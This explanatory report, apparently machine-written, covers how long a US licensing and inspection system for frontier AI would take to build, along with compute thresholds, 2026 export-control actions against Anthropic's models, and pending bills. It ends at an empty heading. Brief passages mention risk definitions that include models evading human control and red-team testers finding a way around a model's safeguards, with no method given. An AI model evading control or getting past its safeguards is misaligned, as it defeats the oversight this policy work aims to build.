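# How long it would take to build a licensing and inspection system for frontier AI

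## The parts of a licensing system and how their lead times are measured

A licensing system for frontier AI is a set of laws, offices and routines under which a developer needs the government's permission before it trains, uses or releases one of the most capable AI models. Governments run comparable systems for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. A government could use a pause in frontier AI development to build such a system. The time needed to build it would affect how long the pause had to last and how much of the work the government could finish before the pause began.

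### Frontier models, training compute and pauses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defined frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Toner and Fist, who drew on workshops at two Washington research centers, pointed out that the two definitions cover increasingly different sets of models over time. A model that meets the danger-based definition still meets it after rivals have overtaken it, so that class keeps growing, while the capability-based definition drops older models as newer ones surpass them. They preferred to focus on the most capable current models, where governments know least about what comes next.

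Most frontier AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, because it is easier to measure than capability or danger. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10^21 operations and that of GPT-4 at about 2×10^25.

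A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule since withdrawn, used 10^26. Compute thresholds are attractive because developers know how much compute they plan to use before they start training. As Belfield notes, they often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. However, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

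Compute is also an imperfect proxy for risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute a given capability requires. By late 2026 this had become a practical problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. A licensing law with a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) considered this bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. A threshold also gives developers an incentive to stay below it. Toner and Fist compare the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large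 payments into small ones. Compute still works as a first filter, provided the regulator can add other criteria and change the threshold.

A pause is an agreed or ordered halt, for a set time, to training or releasing more capable frontier models. Much of the debate in 2026 was about a milder measure, which supporters call pacing, that would slow development without stopping it. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a version in which developers would adopt common limits and stay at each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Kaplan welcomed the discussion. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes another version, in which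 companies could use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. Under pacing, a regulator would still have to deal with new models while it was being set up.

### Licenses and weaker instruments

A license is official permission that a developer must have to train, use or release a model. Registration puts a developer or a model on an official list. Notification means that a developer tells the government about something it plans to do or has done, such as a large training run. In a voluntary review, a developer lets officials test a model before release, though no law requires it to.

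If the regulator does nothing, a developer can go ahead after filing a notification, but has to wait if it needs a license. A registry is therefore useful from its first day with little more than a form, a secure database and a few staff, whereas a licensing office that cannot yet judge applications must either delay every model or approve them all. Toner and Fist similarly called a registry of large models ready to start and listed licenses for training among the ideas that were hard to implement at the time. They expected the office running the registry to grow into a more capable regulator. Belfield describes the same progression for developers, who would first notify the government of a planned training run, later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval.

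*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) separates licenses for hardware, training and deployment. In its example, Microsoft holds a license for a data center, while OpenAI holds one to train a model there and another to release it. A license for release alone would come too late to prevent some harms, since a thief can steal a model from a badly secured cluster before anyone applies to release it. But a release-only system is quicker to build, because each added stage needs another set of rules and another kind of inspector.

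As of December 2026, the United States has no licensing statute for AI models, though several bills are pending. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a federal permit for advanced AI work, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). For now, the United States has a nominally voluntary review, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes as licensing in all but name. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have been enforceable since August 2026, but they do not include a license. China operates a filing system for algorithms and generative AI services.

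### The case for licensing and the doubts about it

The argument for licensing is that it applies before harm occurs, while liability and most other law act afterward. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why acting afterward may be too late for frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. They treat a license as one of several ways to enforce safety standards, and they warn against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that governments have usually built regulators after catastrophes. The US, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon.

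Many proposals borrow from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States. The psychologist Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like regime to Congress in 2023, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in a framework the same year. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the model fits AI. Under what they call approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. The testing requirement and the approval decision reinforce each other, because a firm tests more, and more carefully, when a regulator with a higher standard than its own will read the results.

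For licensing to work, the regulator must be able to identify the product and its maker, measure its risks, verify that the tests took place, and catch anyone who evades the process. Medicines meet these conditions fairly well. A molecule stays the same from trial to pharmacy, and researchers can count cases of liver damage across thousands of patients. But an AI model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear which changes make it a new product. There is also no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate their probability, and a model may behave better in tests than in use. Carpenter and Ezell judged the main obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

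Carpenter and Ezell avoid calling licensing impossible. The FDA's powers grew in steps. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. Crises and advances in pharmacology and statistics set that pace, so the dates are a poor guide to how fast a government could build a regulator deliberately. They do suggest that a regulator's tests cannot be much more advanced than the science they depend on. Carpenter and Ezell also concede that if a regulator learns gradually, the worst harm might happen before it has learned enough.

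Two other objections concern power. Smith, who supports licensing, warns that complex requirements could entrench the few companies able to meet them. Officials can also use discretion over releases for political ends, so the Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with disclosure and judicial review. Mark and Scher, who favor approval regulation, think ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Assessing that objection requires a time estimate for each part of the system.

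### The eight parts

A working system has eight parts, listed roughly in the order a government would start on them, though it can work on several at once.

1. Legal power: a statute allows an agency to demand information, refuse permission and penalize a developer that goes ahead without it.
2. Rules: the agency turns the statute's general terms into specific duties, such as which models need a license and what an application must contain.
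3. Reporting and a registry: developers tell the regulator what they are training and where, and the regulator keeps the record.
4. Technical standards: these fix what counts as an adequate evaluation or an adequate safeguard.
5. A test procedure: this is the working routine by which an evaluator gets access to a model, tests it and reports a result that a decision can rest on.
6. Inspectors: trained people check whether a developer's claims match its records, its computers and its conduct.
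7. Money: an appropriation, which is a law that lets a US agency spend, or a fee on the regulated companies pays for everything else.
8. The first license: the office takes a real application from submission to decision, and finds out whether the other parts work together.

Some designs move part of the work outside government. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would create a Commerce Department official to license and oversee these organizations. The government then needs fewer evaluators of its own, but it has to approve the verifiers before they can assess anyone.

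### Lead time and the critical path

Lead time is the calendar time from the decision to build something until it works, including waiting. It can be far longer than the work itself takes. Suppose an agency's staff need four months to draft and revise a rule. Under notice-and-comment rulemaking, the normal US procedure, the agency must also publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them before it issues the final rule. Hiring more lawyers doesn't shorten a 60-day comment period. With time for review by other offices, four months of work could easily take a year.

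Work and waiting are shortened in different ways. Extra staff can shorten work that several people can share. Usually only a change in the law, or a decision by whoever is causing the delay, can shorten waiting. For example, an agency with legal grounds to do so can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and goes out for comment afterwards. Neither remedy shortens some kinds of work, such as a trainee inspector's year of supervised practice, which takes just as long whether the agency hires one trainee or ten.

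The best guide to lead time is how long similar work has taken. Deadlines in a bill are weak evidence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the new official 180 days for each of three sets of rules, which reflects what its drafters wanted more than what an agency would manage. Delays before a bill's measures take effect are more informative because they set a minimum. Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, another pending bill, would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

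The shortest possible total time is the length of the critical path, which is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Adding up the lead times of all eight parts would overstate the total, because some can run side by side. Suppose a system has only three tasks. Writing a rule takes 6 months, and training inspectors takes 18 months and can start on the same day. Reviewing the first application takes 3 months and can't start until both are done. The total is 21 months (18 + 3), while adding all three durations would give 27. The earliest any task can finish is its own duration plus the latest finish among the tasks it waits for.

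In this example, the rule could take up to 12 months longer without delaying the system, and finishing it in 2 months instead of 6 would not shorten the total. Cutting the training to 10 months would bring the total down to 13. Cutting it to 6 would bring the total down to 9, but any further reduction would require a faster rule or review. The total also depends on which steps must wait for others. If the inspectors cannot start training until the rule specifies what to inspect, the total becomes 27 months.

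### Four questions about each part

Whether a pause would help to build a given part depends on four questions.

A pause can be shorter if some of the work is done before it begins. In the example, a 12-month pause that started on the same day as the work would end 9 months too early. If the government had begun training inspectors 9 months before the pause, 12 months would be just long enough, even if the rule was still unwritten when the pause began.

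Political will and money can shorten some lead times. Congress can pass a law in days when it wants to, and a larger budget can pay for more test engineers, but new inspectors still need time to gain experience.

The lead time of each part depends partly on whether it must wait for another. A registry can open once there is a legal duty to report, even if the safety standard is unfinished. Inspectors can learn computer security before the rules exist, but they can't learn to apply the rules until afterwards.

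A pause in AI development could keep some parts of a licensing system from going out of date, which an early start and a larger budget cannot do. A hiring system or a fee schedule stays useful when a stronger model appears, but a test may not if the new model can do things the test's designers never thought to look for. A compute threshold also becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less compute. Evaluators may have to keep revising tests and thresholds for as long as the models keep changing.

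## What existing powers allow before a licensing law is passed

Congress may take years to pass a licensing law, but the US government can act on a frontier model without one. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two best models within hours. It also persuaded OpenAI, by request alone, to delay the general release of another model by about two weeks. Both actions were fast because neither required a new statute, a new rule or a trained inspectorate.

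### June to October 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In response, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process to test models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."

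An earlier draft of the executive order asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The 30 days in the signed order don't cap the total delay, because they end when trusted partners get the model, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. The order doesn't define those partners or set a date by which everyone else must have access.

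On June 12, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. After a review, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

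Meanwhile, OpenAI had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only as a preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies got access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI proposed customers' names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI said this was because the framework didn't exist yet. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

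The framework was due on August 1, and a White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the companies that came to Washington the next day were there to review what Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described as a current draft, and she found it unclear whether the text was finished. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered. Because nobody outside can check what the agencies finished, the framework's timing is weak evidence of how long it takes to build a working test procedure.

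Neither of the June restrictions outlasted the summer, and the administration did not move toward a formal licensing system afterward. On September 29, Trump signed another order, making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). On the same occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

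### Export controls

Export law already includes a licensing system, but its licenses are for sending things abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 statute. Its control list covers more than 3,000 items, including software and data as well as hardware, that require a BIS license for export to at least some countries. Under the "deemed export" rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague has exported it to that colleague's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States.

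BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies immediately, without notice-and-comment rulemaking. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government did not publish the legal basis for its letter to Anthropic, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it most likely rested on the same export control regulations. He described the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

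It is uncertain how much of a model the regulations cover. Rozenshtein considers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the clearest case. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when customers use a model over the internet, so a control on weights alone would not affect those customers. It would mainly lock out the developer's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Certain outputs, such as information needed to develop software for cyberattacks, could also count as controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters could not reliably block those outputs, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

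The weakest legal claim is that using a model remotely counts as an export. Regulators have not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software this way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

Even on the broadest reading, export controls are a poor substitute for a license to release or train a model. They restrict access by foreigners. Americans lost Fable and Mythos only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, and a developer that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans. The regulations also generally exclude software that its maker has published without restrictions, so they give the government little control over a developer that gives its model away. And a company could keep training a stronger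 model in the United States with staff who are citizens or permanent residents.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense, a term Congress has repeatedly widened. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI reporting was in force, examines how far the Act could extend.

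The Defense Production Act's firmest use is to collect information. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," and the 2023 order appears to have relied on it to make developers report on large models. Critics objected that the Act is about producing things, not restricting them. The memorandum considers that argument legally dubious, but it acknowledges that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry and that open-ended reporting was unusual. A reporting requirement also does not let the government refuse a developer permission to proceed.

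Title I of the Act comes closer to a license. It allows the president to make companies perform certain contracts before others, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities." In theory, the government could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that meet its safety conditions, or order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. According to the memorandum, this is unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used its power over contracts to speed up the production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies rather than to stop production.

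Section 708 may be the most useful provision for a pause. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. Without that defense, competitors that agreed to stop or slow down together would have reason to fear such a suit. The memorandum mentions agreements to pause or pace the growth of training runs. However, a developer could decline to join and keep going.

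The Defense Production Act could also help with staffing. Section 703 lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service process and pay them more. But Congress renews the Act for limited periods. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so using these powers now depends on a later extension.

### Voluntary agreements

The government can also ask developers to let it test their models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements earlier. Such agreements need no legislation, but they are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps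 in the new framework: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

Another difficulty is that there was no agreed standard for what counts as safe enough, so testing before launch could not settle whether Anthropic's model Fable should stay on the market. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers worked with Anthropic before the launch and together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department still forced it offline after launch. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had since demonstrated a way around the safeguards.

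### Whether this is already licensing

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article on "de facto licensing," accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He also thinks OpenAI agreed to the staged release with Anthropic's treatment two weeks earlier in mind. Roytburg and Nolan report similar criticism from Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls it a "backdoor" one.

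Rozenshtein found the legal basis for the Anthropic letter plausible but the facts unclear. He argued that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to give it meaningful standards and a defined process.

The administration rejects the licensing label. Under section 3(c) of the order, its framework cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," and the order's opening section criticizes "overly burdensome regulation." Newsday reported that Trump had canceled a signing planned for May because he disliked the draft, and that he told reporters he didn't want anything to get in the way of the US lead over China. Sacks presented the export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws,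 which other public models could also find. OpenAI described its own limited release as a short-term step, and in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it opposed making this kind of access process the "long-term default."

The disclaimer applies only to the framework. Another clause in the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including those over exports, so the Commerce Department's letter did not breach the order, though it made the word "voluntary" less convincing. Anthropic was under a binding restriction for 18 days, but OpenAI was never under one, and its reasons for agreeing can only be inferred. No developer is known to have refused a request under the framework, so the claim that the framework is compulsory in practice rests mainly on these two cases.

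### What a license would add

Under a licensing statute, a developer could read the criteria before applying, but the 2026 tests are classified, the framework is unpublished, and the letter to Anthropic did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic and its competitors could not look up whether the government would treat every narrow way around a safeguard as grounds for a recall. Anthropic warned that such a standard would essentially force frontier developers to stop releasing models.

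A statute could also entitle a developer to a hearing and an appeal. Executive Order 14409 gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, and critics of the June restrictions complained that there was no appeal process. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. Conner wants disclosure and court review, wants any restriction on a model to be temporary, and would consider letting Congress override it.

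The order also doesn't give anyone a right to enter a developer's offices or data centers. Evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them, under negotiated confidentiality terms. A subpoena under the Defense Production Act could produce documents, but checking them against the computers and the people who run them would require inspectors with a legal right to enter the sites.

The order also provides no new money, so agencies must carry it out with existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service could not tell how they would fund some of the work. For example, the order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

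Finally, a president can end a system that a predecessor set up by executive order. Biden signed his AI order on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months later. Developers have less reason to build compliance departments, and engineers have less reason to become inspectors, if the system might end that soon.

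## Drafting the licensing law in advance

Officials can draft a licensing law before a majority in Congress supports it. This is one form of standby legislation, which is law prepared before the emergency it is meant for. The draft still has to pass Congress. In the other form, a legislature passes the law in advance but leaves it inactive, so only a decision to activate it is needed later.

### What a usable draft contains

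A draft that lawmakers could pass within days has to settle seven matters:

- The trigger is the event or official finding that brings the powers into force. The draft also has to name the person who makes the finding.
- Definitions fix which models and developers the law covers.
- Delegated powers let officials decide by rule or order what the drafters could not foresee.
- The body in charge can be an existing agency or a new one. A new one needs a way to appoint its head and hire its staff.
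- Money comes from an appropriation or from fees.
- Court review determines where a developer can appeal, and whether a restriction stays in force in the meantime.
- An end date forces the legislature to look at the powers again once the emergency has passed.

Turning a policy paper into a bill means settling all of these questions, most of which the paper can leave open. Drafting the bill in advance gets this work done before the emergency.

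### Precedents from 1939, 2008 and 2020

Britain's Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939 went through Parliament in one day, August 24, ten days before Britain declared war. A subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, had worked on emergency legislation since the 1920s. The short Act let the government make regulations for public safety and defense, and it expired after a year unless Parliament extended it. The first large set of regulations followed the next day.

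Preparing the 1939 Act in advance probably saved little time on the statute and much more on the regulations under it. In 1914, with much less groundwork, Parliament passed the Defence of the Realm Act four days after Britain entered the First World War, but had to amend it that same month and replace it in November. The 1939 legislation also needed changes. MPs objected to Regulation 18B, which allowed detention without trial, and the government narrowed it in November 1939. In May 1940 Parliament widened the 1939 Act so that the government could direct people's labor and property.

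In April 2008 two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a ten-page memo on rescuing the banks, known as the "Break the Glass" plan. Lehman Brothers failed five months later. On September 20 the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill requesting $700 billion to buy the banks' mortgage assets, the remedy Kashkari and Swagel had preferred. The rescue act became law 13 days later, on October 3, after the House had rejected one version and Congress had rewritten most of the bill. The Treasury's text had barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions, but the final law allowed review, released the money in installments and created new oversight bodies.

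The memo may have saved the Treasury some weeks of comparing options, but it provided almost no statutory text. On October 14 the Treasury replaced the memo's preferred remedy with one of its listed alternatives, announcing that it would put $250 billion into bank shares. This required no new law, because Congress had very broadly defined the assets the Treasury could buy.

The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 is the best case for advance drafting. After a 2016 exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic, officials drafted a pandemic bill and kept it in reserve. In early 2020 they adapted it to the new virus. The government introduced the bill on March 19, and it became law six days later. The Act was more than 300 pages long, and drafting that much law from scratch would normally take months. Ministers still added material while Parliament considered the bill, including protection for tenants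 against eviction. Under pressure from MPs, they also accepted a vote every six months, in addition to the two-year expiry date. The government imposed the lockdown itself under a different statute, from 1984.

All three laws passed within two weeks of reaching the legislature, but two of them are British, and a British government usually controls both the majority and the timetable in the House of Commons. The American law failed once before passing and took the longest, at 13 days, which is a better guide to how quickly Congress could act in a crisis.

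### The AI texts that already exist

By December 2026, Congress and outside groups had produced at least ten texts that drafters of a licensing law could draw on. They differ most in who would need the government's permission.

| Text | Stage | What it would create |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI proposal | Policy paper | Licenses for training, data centers and applications; a shutdown power |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Pending bill | A federal permit for advanced AI work |
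| MONITOR Act | Pending bill | Approval before release |
| AI Safety Review Office bill | Lapsed, January 2025 | Government review before deployment |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Pending bill | Compulsory government testing before release |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Unpublished | A power to block releases |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Licenses for verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending bill | Licenses for verifiers; emergency orders |
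| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending bill | Emergency shutdown orders |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Safety duties; emergency orders |

The most complete licensing scheme is also the furthest from being a bill. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes three licenses. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Cloud providers and data centers would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which takes only about 250 chips running at 400 trillion operations a second each. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need the third, with automatic approval for close copies of existing applications. A bipartisan commission would run the system on fees from the companies. The paper does not address court review or set an end date for the system. It also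 proposes building the regulator out of the US AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed and given a different mission.

On December 19, 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced something closer to a working text. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to open an AI Safety Review Office, whose functions included designing an evaluation and reviewing models before deployment. Eight named agencies would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more, and it could have hired up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended 15 days after its introduction.

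The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would begin with testing and leave licensing for later. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not comply, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to be catastrophic, notes that the recommendation could include licensing or a new agency. Congress would have to pass a second law to put the recommendation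 into effect.

Three senators have also been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. They are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They had published no text by mid-September, and Cruz had canceled a committee session planned for before the August recess.

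### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

The most developed text is the FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from early June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that the June draft reused older bipartisan bills, including one to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into statute. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors took seven weeks to produce the new version. Trahan proposed further revisions in November, but the provisions described here are from the July bill.

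The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would license independent verification organizations, not developers. These organizations would assess the largest developers, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

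The Secretary could then issue a two-stage order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could do this if there were a "present or impending" risk that the model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. To issue one, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too imminent. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the slowest, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapses. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, so the two orders together could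 stop a model for up to 135 days. The Secretary could renew the final order any number of times, with a new finding each time.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A single federal court in Washington, D.C. would hear challenges to final orders, which would stay in force unless the court ruled otherwise. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

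Each of these orders requires a finding about a particular developer's model, so a general pause would take a separate case against every frontier company. The section could also narrow the government's current powers, because it would be the only legal means of restricting a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if it were based on that risk, though officials might cite different grounds.

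Of the seven matters, the bill handles the trigger, court review and end dates well, but it is weak on the body in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that only one line, in the definitions, provides for the official who would write the rules, which are due within 180 days. The June draft had a full section on the agency and authorized money for it. The post also found broken cross-references, such as one to "subsection (l)" of a section that uses numbered paragraphs. Clerks can fix such errors in an afternoon, but the errors show that even the most advanced bill is not ready for an emergency vote.

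Two other proposals include powers to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a developer loses control of a model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department's cybersecurity agency would first have to decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The SAFE AI Act would combine safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks with an emergency power against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," as its sponsors put it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text in November.

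A drafter of a licensing law could take the approval requirement from the MONITOR Act, the office from the 2024 bill, and the emergency orders and court review from FRONTIER. Combining them would still take work, since the three texts define their terms differently and put different officials in charge.

### The end of the 119th Congress

Any of these bills that has not become law by January 3, 2027, when the 119th Congress ends, will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the same day, but it will have to go through committee again, even if a committee had already approved it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

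Democrats will hold both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). They will set the agenda, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so some Republicans would still have to agree, and President Trump could veto the result. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had signaled that the House would not act before the election, and that obstacle goes away. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own frontier AI framework in the fall and is in line to lead the committee. Rep. Ted Lieu, who sponsored the kill switch bill, has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. A select committee might settle disputes over which committee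 is responsible, but it would need time to organize.

The hardest disagreement is over state law. FRONTIER would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. The July version is narrower. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise such a minimum. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is useful only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws.

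### Whether a ready draft shortens the path

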